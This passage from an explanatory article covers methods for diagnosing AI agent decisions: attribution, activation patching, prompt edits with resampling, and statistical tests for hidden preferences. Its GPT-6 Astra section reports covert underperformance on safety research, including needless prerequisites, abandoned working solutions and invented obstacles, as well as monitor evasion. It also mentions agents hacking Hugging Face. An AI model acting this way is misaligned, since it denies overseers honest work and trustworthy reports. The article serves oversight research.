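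$$\Delta\ell = \ell(t_{\text{wrong}}) - \ell(t_{\text{right}})$$

The method traces this difference back through the layers and divides it among the tokens of the prompt. In one case, a model wrote a comma although the user had forbidden commas. The attribution gave the word "commas" in the instruction almost no weight against the error, whereas in a larger model the same word counted clearly against it.

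The approach applies only to failures that changing a single token can fix. Tan and colleagues accepted an alternative token only if substituting it led to the correct answer and the model had given the wrong token a clearly higher probability, which ruled out most failures.

| Benchmark | Failures | Failures with a usable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 91 | 40.7% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% |
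| EvalPlus (coding) | 270 | 19.6% |
| GAIA2 (agent tasks) | 300 | 17.0% |

The rate was lowest for agents, whose prompts averaged over 12,000 tokens. In 68% of the GAIA2 failures, the researchers found no alternative token that led to recovery. Those failures didn't necessarily have many causes, because the model had only four billion parameters and may have lacked the ability to complete the task even after a correct first step.

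When a usable pair did exist, the attribution was often informative. In 57 such cases from the other three benchmarks, the researchers judged that the weights on the prompt's tokens were enough to explain 34. For the other 23, they traced the difference layer by layer, which explained some of them but left many of the mathematical errors unexplained. These judgments are partly subjective. Two annotators agreed on only 47–71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before discussing the categories, and on 88% of the coding cases afterward.

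An intervention provides firmer evidence. In 60 failures from all four benchmarks, the researchers masked the highest-ranked tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This worked every time and took 1.7 tokens on average. The method finds tokens that influence the error, although removing them may not produce the right answer. It also explains less than a circuit would, since "the model gave this instruction too little weight" doesn't explain why it did.

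In the running example, about six of the 20 calls selected for circuit analysis were the right ones. If the company's failures resemble those in GAIA2, only about one of the six would have a usable pair of tokens.

### Testing a refund call

The unrequested refund suits a matched pair because the suspected cause is a single retrieved memory. The investigator replaces the memory of a highly rated refund with one of equal length about a highly rated apology, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the model still issues the refund, the pair can't be used for patching, and the investigator has to look for another cause or for a second copy of the same lesson elsewhere in the history.

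Suppose, in an invented example, that the replacement lowers the probability of a refund from 0.90 to 0.10. The investigator then copies activations from the original run into the edited one.

| Activations copied from the original run | Probability of a refund | Share of the lost 0.80 restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0% |
| Strongest single attention head | 0.14 | 5% |
| Ten strongest attention heads | 0.26 | 20% |
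| Ten random attention heads | 0.20 | 12.5% |
| Everything at the last prompt position, in a late layer | 0.86 | 95% |

The last row shows only that the information has reached the position where the model starts its answer, which does not identify the mechanism. The ten strongest heads do little better than ten random ones, so there is no good reason to call them the refund circuit. The investigator can report that the memory causes the refund in this call, and that the ten heads do not explain how.

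To test whether the result holds beyond this call, the investigator would repeat the replacement in other refund calls, with the memories worded and formatted differently. If a steering direction from the first call also prevents refunds in those calls, the company could use it as a safeguard while the mechanism remains unknown. The company would also have to count how many justified refunds the steering blocks.

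## Testing for decisions that the written reasoning does not show

Replacing the memory works in the refund example because the investigator already suspects the memory. Often the chain of thought is the only lead. A choice whose actual cause does not appear there is a silent decision, and it can make triage fail in two ways.

The agent's written reasoning may look ordinary, so neither a rule nor a judge model flags the episode. It may also give a plausible but false reason, which leads the investigator to the wrong call. For example, an agent might skip an identity check at call 15 and write that call 8 already covered it. An investigator who believes this will study call 8, but the cause may be an instruction in the prompt for call 15 that the agent never mentions.

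Silent decisions can come about in different ways:

- The model omits a cause. It reasons about the choice but leaves out something in the input that changed it.
- The model settles on an answer before it finishes the reasoning. The rest of the text may be a good argument for the answer without having led to it.
- The model acts without reasoning about the choice. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, some runs in OpenAI's safety tests of its GPT-6 Astra model consisted only of tool calls, with no reasoning text.

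Researchers call reasoning unfaithful if it does not reflect what the answer depended on. Outcome checks are a poor way to find unfaithful reasoning. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured unfaithfulness on mathematical and multi-step questions and found only a weak or inconsistent link with whether the answer was correct, but a consistent link with the model's uncertainty. Calls whose results vary between reruns may therefore be a better place to look than failed episodes.

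### What models leave out when a hint changes their answer

Researchers usually study causes of a decision that the written reasoning omits by introducing a cause themselves. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, Young checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 switches in response to the five kinds of hint that added text.

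A keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts, which the models wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress this information in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one option, and a short answer has little room for reasons. In either case, a company that saves only final answers loses most of the evidence.

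Keyword matching also overstates how much the thinking text reveals, because a model can mention a professor's opinion and then argue for the answer on other grounds. Young therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The judge found that it did in 69.7% of cases, which leaves about 3,100 switches without an acknowledged cause. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on the hint. The last column of the table shows a looser measure, which counted every keyword match and used a panel of three judge models only for the remaining cases.

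| Hint | Switches | Reasoning relied on hint (Sonnet 4) | Keyword match or panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from a protected answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

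The models' written reasoning disclosed hints that looked like cheating at the highest rate and ordinary social influence at the lowest. That is a problem for using logs to choose which calls to study, because an agent's input is full of ordinary influences. The hint with the lowest disclosure rate was a reminder of the model's own earlier answer. An agent's input contains something similar at nearly every call, because its history includes its earlier choices.

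Some of the cases where the model didn't mention the hint may be due to chance, though. Young ran each version of a question only once, so an unsure model might have switched answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. Reordering the options, without adding any text, moved the answer to the target in 186 runs, or 3%. If the reminder of an earlier answer produced as many accidental switches, they would make up more than a quarter of its 650 cases, and the model would have had no influence to report in those cases.

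The rates also depend on how researchers word the hints. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Yanda Chen and colleagues found 39% in 2025 with less explicit hints. Different judging criteria and a possible model update may also have contributed to the difference. None of these percentages measures how often agents in ordinary work make decisions that their written reasoning does not show.

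Hints that lead to a right answer may be even harder to detect. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A check that looks only for wrong answers would not flag the helpful cases, because their answers are right.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

A different experiment compares the text with the model's activations. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open-weight models on seven reasoning benchmarks. After each step of the reasoning, they used the logit lens, which translates the model's activations into probabilities for the next word. If the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, they counted the model as internally committed to it. They then checked whether the correct answer had already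 appeared in the text.

The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into overlapping types, which gave 168,302 events. In 58.0% of these, the text continued while the internal measure hardly changed. The researchers interpret this as reasoning that continues after the model has committed to an answer.

The 58.0% is weak evidence for that interpretation by itself. As Li and colleagues describe the category, a step could also qualify if the probability stayed low throughout and the text had mentioned the correct answer as one possibility. In 85% of these events, the internal measure had not locked onto the answer at least two steps before the text stated it. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that had settled on a wrong one would appear undecided.

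The experiments in which Li and colleagues changed the reasoning are more convincing. In one, they cut the text short and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut at one of these supposedly empty steps than when they cut at a random step of the same response. In another, replacing the text of such steps with other text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is within the range of chance, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered it more. So the model did not need some of the text that looked like reasoning.

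These results come from benchmark questions and models of at most 32 billion parameters, but a probe can predict a web agent's error before the agent writes anything, which suggests that the same can happen with actions. So a line like "a refund would settle this" near the end of a chain of thought may not be where the model decided. To check, an investigator can delete everything after the first sentence of the reasoning and let the model act. If it issues the refund as often as it does with the full reasoning, the later sentences were probably not needed for the decision.

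### Causes that turned up in ordinary prompts

Planted hints can show only that models omit causes researchers thought of in advance. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looks for causes that occur naturally. The researchers, from Anthropic and its fellowship program, built CHIVE, which samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. One model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behavior. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, samples new responses and counts how often the behavior still occurs. A separate judge reviews the result.

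In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function with parameters named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 responses (87%). With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", it did so in one of 30. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters did lowered the error rate only to 73%. The names were the main cause of the errors, though an investigator might have guessed that the model was bad at arithmetic.

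The main experiments used models without written reasoning. When Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, it also found decisions that the written reasoning did not show. One user asked the model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only four of 30 responses.

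Another user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 responses, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead. The model planned the timeline in detail in its reasoning, but in 27 cases it wrote nothing there about how to portray Wilson. After the agent replaced his name with a fictional one, the peace-seeking character appeared in only three of 30 responses. Because the reasoning in those 27 cases omits the choice, it contains no false explanation for an investigator to catch.

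Karvonen and colleagues present these as examples and do not estimate how common such cases are.

### Whether reading the activations helps

The activations might contain a cause that the text omits. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by turning their experiments into a prediction task. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behavior. A case counted as true if the edit had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points.

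Some versions of the predictor could also use one of three tools on the model under study: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), or a natural-language autoencoder (which writes a description of activations). None of these versions did better than a predictor that saw only the transcript. This held for two target models, and with either GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor.

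The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, which were already visible in the transcript, but they rarely detected the connection between the two. Among the edits that changed the behavior, the causal link appeared explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output in only 0.6% of cases. The researchers, whose colleagues at Anthropic use such tools in safety evaluations, recommend treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

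For triage, this means reading the activations of a chosen call may add little to reading its text when the question is what in the input caused the behavior. Circuit analysis may still be useful. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching, because a predictor that could intervene would nearly be running the experiment itself. Most of the behaviors were also simple, and the same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a hidden habit into a model.

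*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* compares traced circuits with the text of the reasoning to detect unfaithfulness, and reports better performance than existing methods on four datasets. However, the labels in those datasets come from observable signs of unfaithfulness, not from experiments that changed the input, so a detector could match them well without identifying what caused the answer.

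A judge model that reads the transcript can name a plausible cause for a decision without being able to tell whether that cause mattered. In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues used posts about personal disputes to which the user had added an opinion. In 150 cases the opinion changed the target model's verdict, and in 150 it agreed with the verdict the model would have given anyway. When asked to explain the verdicts, the judge, Opus 4.8, attributed them to the user's opinion every time.

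### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be highly informative even if it doesn't exactly reflect the model's computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) claims that monitoring the reasoning for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

A real investigation offers some support for this. Redwood Research, a safety research organization, studied how OpenAI agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the work would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

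The prediction task supports the same conclusion. The predictor that read only the transcript reached an AUC of 0.87 with reasoning switched on and 0.81 with it off. The two figures come from different sets of cases, so the visible reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

A model can need written reasoning to reach an answer even if the text is a poor record of when it settled on one. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, Li and colleagues found that written reasoning tended to improve accuracy most where it was the least reliable guide to when the answer formed (a correlation of −0.42), although one planning benchmark accounts for much of that link. This complicates the argument that on hard tasks at least some of what matters should be in the text, because the model can't do all the work internally and has to write down intermediate steps.

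### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

Before Astra, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, reports that monitorability, the extent to which someone can detect misbehavior from the reasoning, has decreased relative to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as substantial and present at most output lengths.

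OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, but suggests this risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the argument about hard tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better behavior, but flag counts alone can't distinguish better behavior from undetected misbehavior. If the monitor relied partly on the reasoning text, some of the drop could come from misbehavior it no longer detected.

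The argument about hard tasks may also weaken over time. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which repeat some of their internal processing before writing each word. The safety experts it quoted worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until reasoning becomes completely opaque. According to Inc. Russia, an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that newer models are increasingly able to solve complex tasks without writing detailed intermediate steps.

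OpenAI's researchers also found decisions in their own work that the written reasoning did not show. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes their account. On safety research, Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the session.

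To test the suspicion, the researchers gave Astra matched coding tasks that they described as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. Sol showed essentially no gap. Most of Astra's gap remained after the researchers excluded refusals and sessions whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help. The gap shrank substantially only when they removed every session with even brief ethical doubt in the reasoning.

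The text contained a clue to the decision but did not state it, and the clue does not establish a motive. One OpenAI researcher saw no evidence of a strategy and thought the model might consider the tasks dubious but not want to refuse openly. Comparing two descriptions of the same work exposed the problem.

### Editing the input and resampling

An investigator can make the same kind of comparison for a single call:

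1. Name a suspected cause in the input, and decide in advance what counts as the behavior.
2. Make a second version of the input in which something neutral of similar length replaces the suspected cause.
3. Run the model many times on both versions, with the same settings and the reasoning generated anew each time.
4. Compare how often the behavior occurs.

In the skipped identity check, an example with invented numbers, the agent writes that the customer sounds sure of the order details and goes ahead without the check. The prompt also contains the instruction "Aim to close each case within two minutes", which doesn't appear in the reasoning. The investigator replaces this line with an unrelated instruction about how to sign messages. To check the reason the model gave, they run another test in which they keep the time target but rewrite the customer's message to sound unsure.

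| Input | Runs that skip the identity check |
|---|---|
| Original | 14 of 20 |
| Time target replaced | 5 of 20 |
| Customer sounds unsure | 13 of 20 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one between the first two rows if the edit had no effect. Those rows contain 19 skipped checks in 40 runs. If the edit made no difference, every way of dividing the 19 between the two sets of runs is a matter of chance, and the two-sided probability is

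$$p = 2\sum_{k=14}^{19} \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{19-k}}{\binom{40}{19}} \approx 0.01$$

The time target therefore very probably affects the choice, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The observed difference is 45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 66.

The model's own explanation has much less support. Making the customer sound unsure changed the result by one run in 20. An effect is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 32 percentage points to a rise of 23, but the investigator has no good reason to pursue that explanation first.

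The time target could affect the action directly, or it could shape the reasoning without appearing in it, for example by making the model less likely to bring up the check. To find out which, the investigator can keep the 20 original reasoning texts, replace the time target in the prompt, and have the model generate only the actions. If the model still skips the check in about 14 runs, the time target acted through the reasoning text. If it skips the check in only about five, the time target mainly affects the action directly.

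The whole test takes 80 runs of one call, far less work than circuit analysis. An investigator who still wants to study the mechanism can use the original and edited prompts as a pair for activation patching.

### Where the test falls short

The main limitation is that the investigator has to suspect the right cause. In the identity check example, the investigator would have missed the cause by testing ten other lines of the prompt but not the time target. The gains that Qian and colleagues calculate can suggest possible causes, because they measure the effect of each piece of history whether or not the reasoning mentions it. The investigator can also ask the model follow-up questions. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors do better when they also see the model's reasoning about such questions. The investigator should still test the model's answers. When Karvonen and colleagues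 asked Qwen3-8B to explain answers that a planted hint had changed, its explanations mentioned the hint in at most 9% of cases.

Testing many candidate edits also makes false positives more likely. If an investigator tries ten edits that have no effect and accepts any p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 40%. A p-value of 0.01 would not pass a strict correction for ten tests, which requires 0.005. The simplest remedy is to rerun the promising edit on fresh samples.

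Small effects take far more runs to detect than large ones. An investigator needs about 160 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 55%. With 20 runs per version, the investigator would usually miss the fall and might wrongly rule out the suspected cause.

An edit may also change more than one thing. Replacing Wilson's name removes the cue for facts about him stored in the model, but it also removes a famous name and a clue to the period. The time target may matter because of its content or just because it is an instruction about efficiency, so the investigator should try several replacements. Karvonen and colleagues used judge models to filter out edits that changed several factors, effects that did not reproduce, and mechanisms that were too vague. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 cases passed.

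Sometimes there is nothing in the input to remove. When a user asked for MATLAB code, one model replaced the user's data with a sine wave. CHIVE's agent traced this to a strong default that also appeared in other MATLAB prompts but never in R or JavaScript. Changing the programming language makes the behavior disappear, but the default is part of the model, and an investigator needs several different prompts to recognize it.

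## Measuring tendencies that no single episode reveals

The sine-wave default was strong enough to show up in a handful of MATLAB prompts, but a weaker tendency can bias thousands of an agent's choices without making any one of them look odd.

A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model chooses. Investigators can measure it as a difference in how often the model picks an option under comparable conditions. Suppose a purchasing agent often chooses between two suppliers with equally good offers. An agent with no preference would pick supplier A half the time, but this one picks A 53% of the time. Unlike a higher error rate, this preference produces no faulty calls, because both suppliers are always acceptable. Outcome checks, rules and judge models therefore have nothing to flag, yet supplier B loses 6% of the orders it would have won from an agent with no preference.

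### Why twenty calls are too few

When the agent picks A, that choice is 1.06 times as likely to come from a tilted agent as from an indifferent one (0.53 divided by 0.50). When it picks B, the ratio is 0.94. The evidence from one call is the logarithm of this ratio, and for a tilted agent it averages

$$0.53 \ln\frac{0.53}{0.50} + 0.47 \ln\frac{0.47}{0.50} \approx 0.0018 \text{ nats}$$

Twenty calls give 20 times as much evidence as one, for a likelihood ratio of about $e^{0.036} \approx 1.04$. An investigator who started out 50% sure of a tilt would typically end up 51% sure. In 20 calls, a tilted agent picks A 10.6 times on average and an indifferent one 10 times. A standard two-sided test would be significant in about 5% of such samples from the tilted agent and about 4% from the indifferent one.

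For an 80% chance of detecting the tilt, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of calls needed is

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.53 \times 0.47}\right)^2}{(0.53-0.50)^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

The number falls quickly as the preference gets stronger.

| Share of choices that go to A | Average evidence per call (nats) | Typical likelihood ratio after 20 calls | Calls needed |
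|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.0018 | 1.04 | 2,200 |
| 55% | 0.0050 | 1.11 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 1.5 | 190 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 5.2 | 47 |

For this kind of cause, triage discards most of the evidence before anyone looks at it. A log of 10,000 episodes with one such choice in each holds more than four times as many choices as the test needs, but the 430 flagged episodes in the running example would hold only about a fifth of the number needed.

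These numbers hold only if the choices are independent. If many of the choices concern the same few products, the agent may be repeating one judgment, and the investigator needs more calls.

### When the mix of tasks creates a preference

Counting choices over the whole log gives a large enough sample, but the count can be misleading. Suppose supplier A delivers faster and supplier B is cheaper in bulk, so that A is the right choice for 60% of urgent orders and 40% of bulk orders. The table shows how A's overall share changes with the mix of orders.

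| Agent | Urgent : bulk orders | A's share of urgent orders | A's share of bulk orders | A's share overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 50 : 50 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| No tilt | 65 : 35 | 60% | 40% | 53% |
| Tilted towards A | 35 : 65 | 63% | 43% | 50% |

In the second row, A gets 53% even though the agent chooses correctly throughout. In the third, the agent favors A by three percentage points in both kinds of order, yet the overall share looks perfectly neutral. More data won't help, because with 10,000 choices the 53% in the second row would be six standard errors from 50%, and an investigator could be nearly certain of a difference that does not come from the agent.

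Real task types can differ by more than this. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes 296 episodes in which an agent edited spreadsheets. The agent passed about 27% of the tasks on individual cells, about 76% of those on whole sheets, and 42% overall, which implies that about 69% of the tasks were on individual cells. If the next batch had equal numbers of each type, the pass rate would rise to about 52% with no change in the agent.

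In both cases, the investigator can fix the comparison by calculating the share for each task type separately and then combining the results using the same weights for both periods. This works only for differences that someone recorded. If the log doesn't show which orders were urgent, the investigator can't separate them from the others.

### Randomizing the choice

A more reliable method is to build the choices in a test environment and decide by coin flip which offer carries supplier A's name. Suppose that in some task an indifferent agent picks the first offer with probability $r$, because that offer is better. A's name is on the first offer half the time and on the second the other half, so A's share is

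$$\tfrac{1}{2}r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The result is the same for every $r$, so neither the quality of the offers nor the mix of tasks can produce a preference for A.

The investigator has to randomize the order of the offers separately. If an agent picks the first of two offers 65% of the time, and an alphabetical listing puts supplier A first in 60% of the calls, the agent picks A in $0.60 \times 0.65 + 0.40 \times 0.35 = 53\%$ of them. The agent would then have a real disposition to pick the first offer, but it has nothing to do with supplier A.

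Position effects of this size and larger do occur. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran over 80,000 trials with agents built on 17 models. In each trial, the agent started with two product pages open in a web shop and had to put one of the products in the cart. The researchers changed the pages before the agent saw them, for example by adding a line that called one product a best seller. They used 50 pairs of products, ten such lines and three conditions (no added line, a line on the first product, or a line on the second), for 1,500 set-ups per model.

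The table shows some of their results as differences in percentage points. On this scale, the supplier tilt is 6 points (53% minus 47%). A negative number in the first two columns means the agent preferred the product it saw second.

| Model | Seen first | Seen first, ratings and prices equal | Higher rated | Added line, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 92.7 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
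| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −23.5 | 46.7 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −47.4 | 48.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | −5.1 | 61.8 | 53.3 |
| People | 4.0 | not tested | 5.0 | not tested |

A preference for higher ratings may be reasonable, but the order of two tabs should not matter. Most of these effects are strong enough to show up in a few dozen trials. The human results are closer to the supplier example. Thirty people made 50 decisions each, and neither the 4-point effect of order nor the 5-point effect of ratings was statistically significant. An experiment of that size could easily have missed a 6-point preference in an agent.

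In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) randomized more features at once, on pages that showed their agents eight products in two rows of four. On each page, they shuffled the positions, put labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" on random products, and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They analyzed between 3,756 and 3,953 choices for each of three models.

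Their statistical model gives each feature a coefficient $\beta$, and the feature multiplies the odds that the agent chooses a product by $e^{\beta}$, all else being equal. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label had a coefficient of 1.06, which would raise a product's share from 10% to 24.3%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same label would raise it from 10% to 42.6%. All three models favored the top row, but GPT-4.1 favored the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose it about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

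The supplier tilt would have a coefficient of $\ln(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$. This is slightly weaker than Claude Sonnet 4's weakest significant effect, a coefficient of −0.135 for the "Sponsored" label, with a standard error of 0.068. With the same standard error, an effect of 0.12 would have fallen just short of significance, even with 3,756 choices. For the supplier tilt, 2,200 calls are enough because a straight choice between two suppliers gives more information per call.

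Neither experiment swapped brand names between products. When Allouah and colleagues kept the products fixed and shuffled only their positions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, and the other two models chose it about 25%. This shows that the models prefer different products, but the reason could be the brand, the price, the reviews or the description. To test for a preference between suppliers, an investigator has to swap the names and keep the rest of each offer the same.

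Swapping supplier names can also make a test unfair, because favoring supplier A is good judgment if A really is more reliable and the agent has reason to know it. The investigator could add two invented suppliers that the model can't know anything about, or state both suppliers' delivery records in the prompt.

Measurements of dispositions can also go out of date. The models in these two experiments are at least a year old. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row. Instructions can also change a disposition, though they don't always work as intended. In the experiments by Cherep and colleagues, a sentence saying that the user distrusts expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of the added lines, but in those by Allouah and colleagues, telling the agent to ignore position made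 little difference. A company should therefore measure a disposition with its own prompt and model version, and repeat the measurement when either changes.

### Matching calls that already exist

When an investigator has only the logs, the next best method is matching, which means comparing only calls that are alike in everything that should affect the choice. For the suppliers, these would be orders of the same type with nearly equal prices, delivery times and quality ratings.

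Matching products on rating and price can reveal a tendency that a stronger influence was hiding. In the original trials by Cherep and colleagues, page order had a significant effect in four of the 17 models. When the researchers used pairs with equal ratings, it had a significant effect in 13. Part of that change may come from the products themselves, because the researchers had to choose new pairs. The next comparison is cleaner because they kept those pairs and edited the pages to make the prices equal as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the second product then grew from 10.5 points to 47.4.

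The size of a disposition depends on how evenly matched the options are. Measuring a preference on identical offers will overstate its effect on ordinary orders, where price usually determines the choice. The investigator should report the effect in both cases.

Matching also shrinks the sample. If one order in five has two nearly equal offers, only 2,000 of 10,000 orders remain, slightly fewer than the test needs. The matched model calls can still differ in something the log doesn't record, such as a phone call from a manager who prefers A.

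### Searching whole logs for patterns

So far the investigator has known which preference to test. Software that searches a whole collection of transcripts can suggest preferences nobody had thought of, though someone still has to check them.

Insights Generator, from the AI company Scale AI, divides the search for patterns in transcripts between two kinds of language-model agent. Scouts read a sample of the transcripts and propose patterns. Investigators then take one pattern each, have a smaller model check transcripts across the collection for it, and mark it as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. In one example, an agent answered difficult academic questions, often by writing Python code. The system reported that in 94 of the 112 wrong answers that involved Python (84%), the code ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing. A person reading one of these episodes would see a modeling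 mistake, but would need the count to know that most of the wrong answers involving Python were of this kind. However, there are few other explanations for a wrong answer when the code runs without errors.

Manglik and colleagues checked the system's findings in several ways:

- The reports on two benchmarks cited transcripts 951 times, and every citation led to a transcript that exists. However, only 62% of the quotations on one benchmark and 41% on the other matched the transcript word for word.
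- The counts that depend on recorded facts, such as the 112 wrong answers, were correct. The 94 depends on a model's judgment, which this check could not confirm.
- Another model read up to three cited transcripts for each finding. It considered about 82% of findings fully supported on both benchmarks, but this figure covers the reports of all the systems in the comparison, not just Insights Generator.
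- Software engineers used a report to improve a spreadsheet agent. Six engineers with an Insights Generator report raised its score on new tasks from 27.0% to 57.4% on average, and six with a report from a simpler system raised it to 43.2%.

The last result is the most practical, but it tests whether a report is useful, not whether each pattern in it is real. No engineers worked without a report, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from their own skill. All six engineers in each group also read the same report, and on a harder benchmark the groups differed by only about two points, which was not quite significant.

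The system's instructions suggest that a Scout read 50 to 200 transcripts, and the collections in these experiments had between 236 and 296. The Investigators therefore tested many patterns partly on the same transcripts that had suggested them, which also weakens the system's confirmation of those patterns. If A happens to do well in the first 150 orders, a test that includes those orders will tend to confirm a preference for A.

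When the researchers removed unsupported findings from the system's reports, judge models preferred the longer, unfiltered report in 13 of 16 comparisons. A team that relies on a judge to compare such reports could therefore choose the one with more false patterns.

OpenAI's guide to what it calls macro evals uses as its example 992 usable transcripts from a simulated car company whose agents handle orders. The method condenses each transcript into a short document, groups similar documents, and ranks the groups by how common and how severe they are. It then calculates a group's lift, which is its share within one type of order divided by its share overall. A lift of 2 means the pattern is twice as common in that type of order as overall.

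The guide groups only transcripts that already have a failed check, a review or some other sign of trouble. It can therefore show that many separate flags share one pattern, but it would not find the supplier tilt, because those orders pass every check. Omissions from the short documents can't form a pattern either. The guide presents its groups as places for a reviewer to look first, and warns that its ranking of suspected causes does not prove causation. The suspected causes are suggestions for tests like those above.

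A third approach is to repeat one task many times and count what the agent does next. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) ran a hacking agent 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines and had a model sort its actions into categories. An algorithm then estimated how often one kind of step followed another. On one machine, after the agent found it had permission to take full control, it did so immediately in 30% of cases and kept exploring in the rest. Any one run would show either a quick success or some harmless extra steps. The estimate is rough, though. If each of the 20 runs reached that point once, 30% would be six runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12–54%. *ATLAS* also notes that the counts don't explain why the agent kept exploring.

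### Testing many patterns at once

Searching a log for many patterns produces false positives just as trying many edits to a prompt does. With 50 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 92%.

The strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.001. To detect the supplier tilt at that level, the investigator would need about 4,700 calls instead of 2,200. A milder method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false patterns among those accepted. The investigator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

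$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{m}$$

and accepts the first $k$ patterns. With 50 tests, the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.001 to qualify by itself, but if ten patterns qualify together, the tenth needs only 0.01. This suits a search whose results will get a second test anyway.

Both methods require the number of tests, which nobody knows when a language model does the searching. A model that reads 200 transcripts and reports three striking patterns has passed over an unknown number of others that didn't stand out. The p-values in an Insights Generator report have this problem, since the instructions to its Investigators call for such statistics but don't mention a correction. The safest remedy is to split the log in half and let the model search only one half for patterns. The researcher writes down exactly what each proposed pattern predicts, then tests those predictions on the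 other half. The correction then has to cover only the patterns that were written down. For the supplier tilt, the second half would need its own 2,200 comparable calls.

### Looking for a confirmed disposition inside the model

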